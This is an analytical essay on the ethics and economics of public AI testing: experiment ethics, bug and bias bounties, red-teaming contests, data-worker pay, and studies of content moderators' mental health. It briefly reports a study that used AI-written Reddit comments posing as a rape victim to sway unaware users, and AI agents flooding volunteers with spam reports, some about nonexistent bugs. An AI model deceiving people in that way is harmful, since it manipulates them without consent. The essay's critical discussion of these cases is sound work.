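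Suppose a developer has two filters for its chatbot and doesn't know which is better. Few people will complain if it gives everyone the first one, but someone will accuse it of experimenting on people if it gives each filter to a random half of its users and compares the results. Yet the comparison gives users only what the developer could have given everyone, and it shows which filter works better. Meyer calls our greater suspicion of the comparison the "A/B illusion", after the industry's name for such tests. She developed the argument partly in response to the uproar over a study in which Facebook had altered the mix of emotional posts that users saw. She and five other ethicists also published a partial defence of that study, which 28 more signed.

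Meyer and her colleagues later examined the illusion experimentally. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* summarises their finding that people seem to object to a randomised comparison of two unobjectionable policies, neither known to be better, but not to imposing either policy on everyone. If so, the word "experiment" may account for some of the hostility to public demos, and critics should explain what is wrong with a demo without relying on that word.

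Meyer's argument is very strong against anyone who would accept a chatbot's release but objects when the developer studies the results. If BlenderBot 3 was going to be online anyway, its users were better off with Meta counting the offensive messages than ignoring them. The argument is much weaker as a justification for putting the chatbot online. Meyer compares two ways of introducing a change, but critics of demos usually want a third option, such as waiting or starting with far fewer people. Her own example of drug trials shows that this is sometimes right. The experiments also concern policies that nobody minds individually. That is not obviously true of a chatbot that may repeat antisemitic tropes, and it is certainly not true of an image editor that undresses people.

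A related reply is that companies change products untested all the time. This does show that critics would be inconsistent if they demanded an ethics board for every chatbot but not for a redesigned shopping site, though it doesn't show that the two are equally dangerous.

### Slow boards and fast products

Developers can also object, largely correctly, that review boards are slow and were not built for products. A chatbot may change every few weeks, and if a board had to approve each change, known faults would remain while it deliberated. Mollen, who is sympathetic to mandatory review, concedes that it adds costs and can encourage people to tick boxes instead of thinking.

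Approval doesn't guarantee that a study is acceptable, either. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum to see whether they changed people's minds. The accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The forum's members did not know about the experiment, so they were treated with less respect than people who clicked through Meta's warning. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". A university ethics committee had let the study go ahead, accepting that the people in it had to be unaware of it.

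But a bad review is weak evidence that reviewing is pointless. According to RNZ (2025), a researcher named Lensen believes a New Zealand committee would have asked how to redesign the study so that people could consent. A redesign was possible, because OpenAI had studied a similar question by having a chatbot reply to existing Reddit threads and comparing its replies with the human ones, so no forum member had to argue with a machine without knowing it. A demo's reviewers could ask the same question about each risk, and tell the developer to use paid testers instead whenever they would work as well.

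A company can run such a review itself. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists an ethics review programme at Microsoft Research, dating from 2013, and a review committee at Google DeepMind, dating from 2019. In 2020 Stanford started a board that looks beyond research subjects to the harm a project might do to society. A review of that kind would have covered the people in Grok's pictures. A company's own committee can work at the company's speed, though its members may find it hard to say no to their employer. It could review the decision to release a system to the public and any major new ability, such as editing photographs, while leaving routine changes to the engineers.

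## Whether payment makes the arrangement fair

Paying public testers would address the objection that companies get useful work for free. Developers already pay some outsiders through bug bounties, prize contests and contracts. But these arrangements differ in whether they pay testers who find nothing, and they don't necessarily pay the most to the people who read the worst material.

### Who pays for a failed search

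A company that hires a security firm to attack its software owes the same fee however many flaws the firm finds, but a company with a bug bounty pays only for results. In *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, a study of bounties for open-source software, Ellis and Bollampalli point out that hunters earn nothing for time spent on dead ends, on flaws outside the programme's scope, or on faults others have already reported. Katie Moussouris, who has helped large companies and governments set up bounties, told Ellis and Bollampalli that bounty hunting was "the worst gig economy job", because an Uber driver who takes someone to the airport at least gets the fare.

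A hunter's expected pay is easy to write down:

expected hourly pay = (p × R) / h

A bounty hunter's expected hourly pay is pR/h, where p is the chance that a search ends in a valid report that nobody else has made first, R is the reward, and h is the number of hours the search takes. On HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations, the average bounty in the year to June 2025 was $1,090, according to its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025). If a search takes 20 hours, a hunter with an even chance of success can expect $27.25 an hour, while one with a 5 per cent chance can expect $2.73. To match the $15 an hour that American contractors earned for work on ChatGPT, a hunter would need a chance of about 27.5 per cent.

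Few beginners are likely to have such a good chance. *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), in which the security company Trail of Bits reviews an academic study of the bounty market, reports that only 4 to 5 per cent of submissions to the public programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment. This figure only approximates p. Ten-minute guesses lower it, so a careful hunter should do better, but it also leaves out every search that never produced a report, which raises it.

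Expected pay also doesn't show the risk of earning nothing. A hunter who makes ten such searches, each with a 27.5 per cent chance of success, has about a 4 per cent chance of working 200 hours for nothing. If the chance of success is 5 per cent per search, that risk is 60 per cent.

Hunters also compete with one another. Suppose ten hunters each spend 20 hours on the same fault and all of them find it. The first to report it gets $1,090, and the company has had 200 hours of skilled work for $5.45 an hour. The company can fairly reply that it never asked for 200 hours, and that nine of the reports told it nothing new. Still, it knows how often it rejects duplicates, while a newcomer usually has to guess. Automated competitors make guessing harder. HackerOne (2025) counted more than 560 valid reports from autonomous software agents, under 1 per cent of the valid reports on the platform. But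 an agent can keep searching overnight for the price of some computing time, so its owner can accept a much lower chance of being paid.

The company also decides which faults count and how much each is worth. Ellis and Bollampalli found that a hunter who disagrees with a rejection has few ways to contest it.

Even so, many of the hunters they spoke to were enthusiastic. They liked the puzzles and the freedom to choose their hours, some used bounties to get a start in a competitive profession, and the money is worth more in countries with low salaries. A hobbyist who would have spent the evening on the same puzzle loses little when the search fails. But Ellis and Bollampalli cite a survey by Bugcrowd, a rival platform, in which over 60 per cent of its hunters called bounties a full-time occupation. A full-time hunter earns less that month when a search fails.

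### A few people earn most of the money

*Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens's report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on interviews with bounty hunters and concludes that they do piecework. Companies welcome hunters from all over the world but don't give them the job security and access that in-house security staff have. In its harshest passage, the report says that insecure workers "prop up a business model centered on rapid iteration and perpetual beta".

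The academic study behind Trail of Bits' review shows that bounties are unevenly distributed. It covered 61 programmes on HackerOne over 23 months and Facebook's own programme over 45. The 7 per cent of participants with ten or more successful reports collected 1,622 bounties, 39 per cent of the total. Since the most prolific hunters also found the most serious flaws, their share of the money was presumably larger. Yet even the top seven on Facebook's programme averaged only $34,255 a year, slightly less than a pest control worker in Mississippi, and the top six on HackerOne averaged $16,544. Trail of Bits suspects that most of them had other jobs.

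The best hunters probably earn more now. HackerOne (2026) reports payouts of $89.1 million in the year to June 2026, up from $81 million the year before. Red Hot Cyber puts the combined earnings of the platform's top 100 hunters at $31.8 million, an average of $318,000 each. That would be a high income for one year but a modest one if spread over a long career.

At the low end of the market, bounties are small. Wordfence (2026), which pays for reports of flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress, awarded an average of $83.23 per valid report in December 2025. At $15 an hour, that covers five and a half hours of work, but no time spent on searches that find nothing. Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money* describes most bounties as closer to $200 than $2,000, and most hunters as young people in countries with a low cost of living.

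The top hunters find more flaws and more serious ones, so their higher earnings aren't unfair in themselves. It is more troubling when the same flaw earns different amounts depending on who reports it. In July 2026 GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, split its bounty in two. Anyone can earn $2,000 for a flaw of medium severity or $10,000 for a critical one, while invited hunters get $7,500 and at least $30,000. One way to earn an invitation is to report four medium flaws, which would earn a newcomer $8,000 and an invited hunter $30,000. GitHub can say that reliable hunters save its staff time. That is true and worth paying for, but it is harder to judge from outside whether it is worth nearly four times as much.

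### What AI developers will pay for

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, on Bugcrowd. *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reported that hundreds of people signed up, and that they found 14 flaws in the first day. The programme covered security flaws such as leaked access keys. It did not pay people for reporting that ChatGPT had insulted them or told them how to do something dangerous.

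OpenAI's reason, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, was that model safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. The company asked people to report them through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

This is a sensible reason for handling the two kinds of report in separate systems, but a poor reason for paying nothing, because a fault that is hard to fix may be just as useful to know about. A better reason for not paying, which OpenAI did not give, is that anyone can make a chatbot say thousands of offensive things, and a fixed payment for each would encourage people to do so.

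The rewards ran from $200 to $6,500 for most flaws, with a maximum of $20,000, and hunters could not publish what they found. Moussouris told TechTarget that the best researchers refuse to give up the right to publish for "pay that isn't guaranteed at all". This is a sound objection to bounties with secrecy terms in general, because contract testers who agree to keep quiet are at least guaranteed payment.

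OpenAI raised its maximum bug bounty to $100,000 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the company increased most rewards again in November 2026 and added bonuses for clear reports and loyal bug hunters. The full $172,000 is for exceptional critical flaws, while ordinary critical flaws in products such as ChatGPT have a base reward of up to $30,000. OpenAI also promised to pay the difference to anyone whose award in the previous 30 days would have been larger under the new rates. These rewards were for security flaws, and the programme still paid nothing to people who reported that a model had produced a slur.

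The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March 2026 fills part of the gap. It mostly covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing or shopping for a user. Participants can earn money by showing that hostile text from a third party takes over someone's agent at least half the time. Quinn gives the top reward as $7,500. Other faults may qualify case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix, so the 2023 reasoning still applies, though less strictly. Reports of ordinary abuse still earn nothing.

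OpenAI pays much more for harmful output about biology. In July 2026, it announced that the top reward in its biology bounty had risen from $25,000 to $50,000. Vetting applicants and binding them to secrecy are easy to justify here, but they limit the best reward for harmful output to people whose record the company trusts. Other developers have also begun paying for reports of AI faults. Google (2026), for example, has added rewards for finding problems in Chrome's AI features.

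OpenAI's top security reward is about 23 times its top safety reward. One explanation is the damage a break-in can do, and another is that other people want to buy security flaws. Trail of Bits notes that the right buyer may pay millions for one, though it doubts that bug hunters look for the highest offer and thinks most decide what to do with a flaw on moral grounds. Nobody else is offering to buy evidence that a chatbot is rude. If rewards partly reflect what else a hunter could do with a finding, they will stay low for the harms ordinary users encounter, however much those harms matter to the users.

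### Prizes for finding bias

Bias bounties, which reward people for showing that a system treats some groups worse than others, are the closest thing to a bounty for those everyday harms. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, searched for programmes up to late 2024 and found five, all run by American organisations. Despite the name, all five were prize contests with closing dates.

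Twitter held the first bias bounty in 2021, after users exposed bias in its picture cropping. It gave entrants the cropping program's code and a week to find new harms, and shared $7,000 among five winners, with $3,500 for the best entry. The nonprofit Bias Buccaneers offered $16,000 in 2022. In 2024 the US Department of Defense offered $24,000 for finding bias in a language model, and Humane Intelligence ran three contests worth about $10,000 each. Bugcrowd's programme was a private service for its customers. The public prizes that Kucenko and colleagues list total about $77,000, less than half of what OpenAI might now pay for one security flaw.

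They also relay criticisms of Twitter's contest by the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Twitter gave no reward or recognition to the people who had first raised the alarm. The scoring also gave more points to harms that affected more people, so entrants had less reason to look for biases against small groups, such as trans people. A contest can therefore pay testers and still steer them away from harms they might have found on their own.

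Entrants usually needed technical skill too. Some people without machine learning expertise entered Twitter's contest, but the named winners were mostly engineers, a computer science student and a company. Kucenko and colleagues want organisers to lower this barrier so that people who can't code can take part. Otherwise the money goes to people who can measure a bias, while those who have suffered from it work for free or not at all.

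### $300,000 and 15,000 people

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for the large developers, runs public contests on a site called the Arena. In October 2026 it opened its largest contest, with $300,000 in prizes for tricking AI agents into breaking their rules. The prize fund was 30 times that of the ChatGPT feedback contest. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors.

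About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's community on Discord, a chat service. An equal split of the prize money would give each of them $20. Many members surely never entered, and if only one in ten did, each entrant's share would be $200. But contests reward the best performers, so a typical entrant can't expect either amount. If the top ten took half the money, for instance, they would get $15,000 each, and the other members would average $10.

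The gap between skilled and less skilled contestants has also widened. When the Arena opened in 2024, contestants could usually get past even the best-defended chatbots within about a day, and the most successful was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that testing agents takes much more technical expertise, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. He thinks the community would be shrinking if the company had not worked to retain its members. Gray Swan has added easier challenges, training certificates, and a way for top performers to join real testing projects.

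These extras make the contest fairer for someone who wants to learn, because she gets more than the $20. They also make the contest a long unpaid audition for people who hope to be hired. The sponsors do well either way. They contribute an average of $75,000 each, before any fees to Gray Swan, and in return thousands of people may attack their models.

Contestants in the public Arena probably see milder material than content moderators do, because every model has its safeguards on and the October contest was about hijacking agents, not collecting abusive content. Gray Swan also runs private arenas, sometimes with the safeguards off, for vetted testers who sign non-disclosure agreements. A contestant who does well enough to be invited to one may therefore see worse material and have less freedom to talk about it.

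### Paid by the hour, for some of the hours

A contract ought to solve the problem of failed searches, because the developer pays for the tester's time whether or not she finds harms, and she knows roughly what she will earn. Most evidence on how such contracts work in practice comes from the wider group of data workers, who write prompts for AI models, rate the replies and label material for training. Some of them also test for harmful replies.

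Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter of the workers relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available. At $15 an hour, someone who worked 29 paid hours and waited another eight unpaid would average $11.76 an hour. The survey's sponsors campaign for better conditions, and workers with grievances may have been more likely to respond, but even a generous allowance for that would leave a lot of unpaid time.

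AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found much the same in more than 50 interviews on four continents, mostly about a platform called Outlier. John, who was about to start a doctorate in literature, took a job there at $15 an hour. In three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which cut his real pay to $11.25 an hour, below the British minimum wage. Workers in Portugal, the United States and Germany estimated that they earned between about $4 and $7 an hour once they counted all their unpaid time. AlgorithmWatch also cites an earlier study of workers in poorer countries, which found that 34 per cent of their time on platforms was unpaid.

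Outlier presents the work as a flexible way to earn extra money. It did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions about wage theft, and its parent company, Scale AI, faces lawsuits in California over similar complaints.

An hourly rate protects testers only if the company counts their hours honestly, and some of these contracts still leave workers, like bounty hunters, at risk of working for nothing. Workers described an on-screen timer that cut their rate when a task ran over and, on some projects, cancelled their pay if they still hadn't finished. One teacher in the United States had spent two hours correcting a document and was about to lose all pay for it because of one error that wouldn't clear. A worker in India earned $20 to $30, but the platform suspended the account and paid nothing.

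Workers also get little support. Only 23 per cent of the American workers had health insurance from their employer, although some screened harmful content. In addition, 87 per cent said they regularly got tasks without enough training.

The table's figures are for a hypothetical person with 20 hours to spare and no special talent for finding faults. The bounty line uses the 5 per cent chance and average reward from the earlier example, and the contract line treats a quarter of the time as unpaid, as John's was.

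| Arrangement | Average pay for 20 hours | Likeliest pay | Who controls the work | Disturbing material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | $54.50 | Nothing | Company sets the scope; hunter chooses when and how to search | Usually little, since most bounties are for technical flaws |
| Prize contest, split equally among 15,000 | $20 | Nothing | Organiser sets the task and the deadline | Depends on the theme |
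| Contract at $15 an hour | $225 | $225 | Developer or vendor sets the tasks, often against a timer | Can be most of the job |

On these assumptions, the contract pays by far the most and is the most dependable, but it gives the tester the least control and may expose her to the worst material. A gifted hunter with an even chance of success would do better to choose bounty hunting, which would bring in $545 on average for the same 20 hours.

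### The worst material earns the least

A Kenyan worker paid $2 an hour to sort descriptions of child abuse and torture for OpenAI would need 86,000 hours, or about 43 years of full-time work, to earn what OpenAI may now pay for a single exceptional security flaw. The comparison is uneven because markets pay for rare skills, and hardly anyone can find such a flaw, while many people can tell that a description of torture is disturbing. But none of the programmes described here pays extra for upsetting work, and some of the most upsetting work pays the least.

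Economists expect unpleasant jobs to pay more than pleasant ones that need the same skills, because otherwise nobody would take them. This holds only if workers have better options. A data worker who told AlgorithmWatch that the job was "a desperate way to get some money when you're unemployed" had little bargaining power.

Even a fair wage would leave such a worker with a grievance if nobody helped her after she had read about child abuse.

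### Does money drive out goodwill?

Some people object to paying testers at all, partly because they worry that money changes why people help. Open-source projects depend on volunteers who give their work away and hope that others will do the same. Ellis and Bollampalli warn that a bounty pays for only one kind of contribution, so volunteers who have worked for years may resent the newcomers. Maintainers also told them that bounty hunters rarely stay to do anything else. In public records from the Internet Bug Bounty, a scheme that pays for reports of flaws in open-source software, 61 per cent of successful hunters had only one accepted report.

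But the interviews also contain evidence that bounties help. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, started a bounty after a contributor said he would stop looking at curl because he needed to earn a living. Stenberg found that the bounty brought in more high-quality reports, and that it uncovered more flaws for less money than the professional audits he had paid for. A volunteer at another project, Django, also thought that bounties kept people involved. The 61 per cent figure doesn't show that money put anyone off, because many of those who had one success might never have contributed without it.

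The objection is stronger for a community project than for a commercial chatbot. Wikipedia's editors might well feel insulted by $5 an article, but a developer that sells its product can hardly insist that feedback on it be free. The developer could still let testers refuse the money or send it to a charity if they would rather volunteer. Ellis and Bollampalli also suggest that a community should help design its bounty before it launches, which would give existing volunteers a chance to object.

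### Does money put pressure on the poor?

A more serious worry is that payment draws poor people into work that harms them. Ethics boards have long been wary of paying research subjects so much that the subjects overlook the risks. In AI testing, the people most likely to accept $15 for an hour of reading abuse are those who badly need the money, and they may also be the least able to pay for therapy afterwards.

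Refusing to pay poor testers would leave them just as poor, and testing would fall to people who can afford to work for free. Paying them less wouldn't reduce the pressure to accept, because someone desperate enough to work for $2 an hour would feel it even at that rate. The sociologist Mira Wallis, who has studied data workers, told AlgorithmWatch that for some of them this work is "the best of bad alternatives". If she is right, taking the work away makes them worse off unless somebody offers a better alternative.

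Some ways of paying testers would encourage them to take on too much disturbing work. If a developer paid a fixed sum for each vile reply a tester drew from the system, a tester who needed rent money would have a reason to keep going when she ought to stop. If it paid more for viler replies, she would also have a reason to look for the worst. An hourly wage, with a limit on disturbing work and full pay for anyone who opts out of a task, would pay her without creating these incentives. It costs the developer more per report, which is presumably one reason it isn't universal.

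A very large prize can tempt people into work they would otherwise refuse. Someone who would never read about torture for $15 might spend months on it for a small chance of $50,000, and would probably overestimate that chance. A developer can reduce this risk by vetting entrants and telling them how many people have tried and failed.

### Junk reports

The most practical objection to payment is that it attracts poor work. Moussouris told Ellis and Bollampalli that the spread of bounties led to "beg bounty" hunters, who send poor reports to many companies in the hope that one will pay. Even before ChatGPT, only 4 to 5 per cent of reports to the big companies qualified for payment. Piece rates have a similar effect on contract testers, as Anthropic found when its early crowdworkers reused one stock request to complete more tasks.

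AI then made it very easy to write a plausible report. In January 2026 Stenberg suspended the curl bounty he had praised, after what he called an "explosion in AI slop reports". According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, most of them false alarms or poor AI-written findings, and the software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April. GitHub introduced its two-tier programme in July partly for the same reason, and it now limits newcomers without a good record to four initial reports.

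Google followed in October, when it stopped taking reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty after warning in March of a surge in AI-written reports, some about bugs that did not exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The programme had paid up to $31,337 for a serious flaw. Google kept its other bounties open and promised news of a redesign in early 2027 (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*).

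Money may not be the only cause of junk reports. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes a similar flood at projects run mostly by volunteers, with some reports sent by agents working on their own. Some senders may want credit or believe what their software told them. Ending payment would probably reduce the junk but not stop it.

GitHub's approach seems better than closing the program. A limit on first reports barely affects an honest newcomer and makes mass mailing pointless. Admitting only hunters with a record would be unfair, because newcomers would have no way to build one, a problem Trail of Bits raised in 2019. The study Trail of Bits was reviewing proposed giving grants to talented researchers whether or not they found anything. This would remove both the reason for sending junk and the hunter's risk of working for nothing, though the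 bounty would then be more or less a contract.

According to ThreatCluster's *Increased AI-Generated Security Reports Overwhelm Open Source Maintainers*, Stenberg later noticed far fewer worthless reports and many more credible ones, but the volume of good reports was itself exhausting maintainers. The Internet Bug Bounty paused its awards to rethink how they should work. On HackerOne, the number of valid reports waiting for a fix rose by 131 per cent between 2024 and 2026, even though companies were fixing critical flaws faster.

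Some software projects now have enough people finding faults but too few to read the reports and fix the problems. The same could easily happen with harmful chatbot output, since people have to judge those reports too. A developer that paid the public generously for reports but hired nobody to read them would be paying people to look at disturbing material for no purpose.

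## What research on content moderators shows

Reading or watching disturbing material for a living can damage people's mental health, but it is much harder to say how many people it harms, how badly, and after how much exposure. Most of the evidence comes from content moderators, and its best-known figure is usually misquoted.

### The survey behind the 93 per cent

*When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper on the mental health of people who test AI systems, cites a survey of 188 content moderators. In that survey, 34.6 per cent of the moderators had moderate to severe psychological distress. Some accounts wrongly give the figure as 93.1 per cent.

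Ruth Spence of Middlesex University and colleagues published the survey in 2024 as *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. The moderators completed the CORE-10, a standard set of ten questions about the past week, covering anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, everyday functioning and risk to oneself. Total scores range from 0 to 40. Only 6.9 per cent of the moderators scored in the healthy range. Most of the rest had low or mild distress, but 47.6 per cent of all the moderators scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression.

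These percentages describe the people who chose to answer. The researchers advertised through professional networks and social media and asked moderators to pass the survey on to colleagues, so nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, acknowledge that people traumatised by the job may have been more willing to respond, and that some respondents may never have been moderators. The study also had no comparison group to show how distressed similar people are in other jobs.

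Spence and DeMarco dealt with the recruitment problem by surveying a single international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. About 80 per cent of its moderators (160 people) replied. Of these, 24.4 per cent had moderate to severe distress, and the same share scored in the healthy range. Again there was no comparison group, but in an earlier study 17.2 per cent of students had scored as moderately to severely distressed. By that standard the moderators were somewhat worse off. Of the 89 who had moved from customer support into moderation, half said their wellbeing had improved. The researchers suggest that the company's counselling service, which it had tailored to moderators, may explain this, though customer support can also be a miserable job.

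### From questionnaires to diagnoses

Interviews give a better idea of what the distress is like. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023), in *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*, interviewed 11 moderators in eight countries whose work included images of child sexual abuse. Ordinary situations that resembled the images set off intrusive thoughts, some moderators avoided children, and many had become cynical about other people. Moderators commonly coped by shutting down emotionally, and one said that colleagues "transform into robots". Some insisted at first that the work had not affected them, but when questioned further, they all described some past or present difficulty. If moderators play down their symptoms like this in surveys, the surveys will underestimate the harm.

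*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) is a report by doctors in Barcelona on a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Neither a single patient nor eleven volunteers can show how common these problems are.

The strongest study so far, *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), includes both a comparison group and interviews by trained clinicians. It surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors, mostly in Asia and Latin America. It also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or did technical support there. The two Seattle groups had similar incomes, education and working hours, but only the moderators expected to see disturbing material.

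| | Moderators (19) | Comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
| PTSD, by clinical interview | 5% | 0% |
| Current mood disorder, by clinical interview | 16% | 0% |
| Major depression at some point in life, by clinical interview | 58% | 27% |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, such as headaches | 89% | 50% |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 11% | 38% |

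Five of the 19 moderators probably had PTSD according to the questionnaire, but the clinicians diagnosed it in only one. This gap matters because nearly every other figure on moderators comes from questionnaires. Among the international moderators, 26 per cent scored above the questionnaire's threshold for PTSD, but the share might well have been much lower if clinicians had interviewed them too.

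The clinicians found more symptoms of trauma among the moderators than in the comparison group, though mostly at levels too mild for a diagnosis. Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. This ratio is based on three moderators with a disorder and nobody in the comparison group, so one more case could have changed it a great deal. Three months later, the groups no longer differed significantly on depression.

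Nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job. More than half had suffered major depression at some point, and for some it may have started before they began moderating. The work still probably contributes to the difference, since many symptoms closely match the material, but the study can't show how much.

### Tests written for social workers

Researchers have few good ways to measure how the work affects moderators' mental health. In *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, Gonzalez and Matias (2025) looked for psychological tests that might suit moderators. They went through 1,673 papers, read 143 that checked whether a test worked in a related occupation, and chose 12 tests to examine closely. Seven screen for clinical problems such as secondary trauma (trauma symptoms that come from other people's suffering). The other five measure experiences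 such as burnout (exhaustion and cynicism caused by work), which is not a medical diagnosis.

Most of these tests suit nurses, therapists and social workers, who meet the people they help. One includes the statement "sometimes I feel helpless to assist my clients in the way I would like." A moderator has no clients, and may be watching something that happened years ago to a stranger in another country. She might disagree with the statement because it makes no sense to her, and her score would then make her seem healthier than she is.

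The Vicarious Trauma Scale has a different fault. Half of its eight items are about the job, including whether it exposes the person to distressing material. Someone who sees more of that material will therefore tend to get a higher trauma score even if she feels well. Researchers can't use such a scale to find out whether exposure causes trauma, because the score is partly a measure of exposure. Spence and her colleagues wrote their own 17-item scale for the 2024 survey, which avoids some of these problems but leaves few other results to compare with theirs.

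Language is a further obstacle. Many moderators work in Kenya, India and the Philippines, but only one of the 12 tests, the World Health Organization's short wellbeing index, has been checked in anything close to the range of countries where moderators work. Gonzalez and Matias therefore warn against using the scores to compare moderation firms in different countries. The same problem would affect a comparison of burnout scores between one company's offices in Manila and Dublin.

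Even so, Gonzalez and Matias have "no doubt" that the work has seriously harmed many people, because interviews, lawsuits, journalism and surveys all indicate that it has. They want researchers to work with clinicians who can make diagnoses, and they don't think companies should wait for better tests before trying to protect moderators. This seems right, because although the weak measures make it hard to say whether a tenth or a third of moderators are ill, either number would justify precautions.

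### How much is too much?

If harm rises steadily with exposure, an occasional tester faces little risk. In both Middlesex surveys, moderators who saw distressing material every day were more distressed than those who rarely saw it. In the 2025 survey, after adjustment for age, sex, location and time in the job, the average CORE-10 score was 16.9 for daily exposure, 12.7 for weekly or monthly exposure, and 12.3 for less frequent exposure. Nearly all of the difference was between daily exposure and the rest. Of the 46 people who saw such material every day, 16 still scored in the healthy or low range.

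In the 2024 survey, daily exposure was associated with a score 3.35 points higher than exposure less than once a month. But the gap shrank to 1.07 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for whether moderators talked to colleagues about upsetting material, heard how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. The researchers concluded that the working environment is of the utmost importance in protecting moderators.

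Exposure may still matter even when the workplace is good. The margin of error around the smaller estimate ran from -1.41 to 3.55 points, which includes the original gap of 3.35. Exposure may also do some of its harm through the factors the researchers adjusted for. If seeing abuse every day makes a moderator withdraw from her colleagues, adjusting for how much she talks to them hides part of the harm.

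Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and the number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing content. They note that most of the moderators did about four hours or less, probably because employers set limits, so the study reveals little about the effects of longer exposure. They suspect that the amount of exposure matters more at higher levels, and that below those levels the characteristics of the workplace and the person matter more. Negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser" were the strongest predictor of PTSD and depression, but this is less informative than it sounds because such thoughts are close to being symptoms of depression.

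Long-term studies of moderators are scarce, so researchers often borrow evidence from emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers, as *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) does. *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* reports that a quarter of an American task force on internet crimes against children had high levels of secondary trauma. Gonzalez and Matias say that even small doses of similar work can harm people in other helping professions. But many of those people meet victims or offenders. Among forensic scientists, those who went out to crime scenes had more symptoms than those who stayed in the laboratory, which suggests that distance helps, though the laboratory staff still had moderate levels of secondary trauma.

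### What protects people who have to look

Meta lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey, which could plausibly help because blood is less shocking in grey and a blurred face shows less pain. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which real moderators worked normally for two weeks and then with altered images for two weeks. Greyscale improved positive mood among the 76 moderators who used it, while blurring reduced it among the 37 who used blurring, apparently because they found it frustrating. Neither reduced negative mood, although the trial was probably too small to detect a modest effect.

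In a different experiment, mock moderators who could adjust the blur with a slider were in a better mood afterward than people who saw the images unaltered. A fixed blur did not have this effect, so control may have mattered more than the blur itself. Lewitzka and colleagues also suggest that hiding details could make things worse. Someone who sees a blurred image of a person asleep on the ground may imagine a corpse, and may then remember what she imagined.

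Some mental coping techniques don't work. In *No evidence of protection*, McDonough and Lewitzka tested whether people could protect themselves from graphic images by imagining bulletproof glass in between. It made no difference to their mood, their anxiety or how often the images came back to them, and the researchers advise against recommending it. Another team showed moderators cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported more stress.

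There is weak evidence that counselling helps. In the 2025 survey, people who used the company's wellbeing service scored about four points lower for secondary trauma than those who didn't, on a scale from 17 to 85, but they were not significantly less distressed overall. People were not randomly assigned to use the service, so the users may have differed from the others to begin with. Concern about confidentiality had a much stronger association with distress. Moderators who worried about it scored five points higher on the CORE-10 than those who didn't. The worry may itself be a sign of distress, but moderators would understandably avoid confiding in a counsellor who might tell their boss what they said.

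In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 people in a resilience programme at TaskUs, an outsourcing company. Moderators attended sessions in paid time to practise calming themselves and managing their thoughts. Their average secondary trauma score, on a scale from 10 to 50, was 21.1 in the first three months and 21.2 about a year later. Burnout rose slightly, from 17.5 to 18.0, although the paper's abstract describes it as declining.

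This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group without the programme, so it doesn't show that the programme works. The researchers all work for TaskUs, which also screens job applicants for psychological suitability. Only 131 of the 311 completed the final survey. Those who didn't had started with slightly higher trauma scores (about 21.8 on average, against 20.2), though some of them hadn't been there long enough to take it. If the worst-affected people tended to leave, the average would look stable even while the work was harming them.

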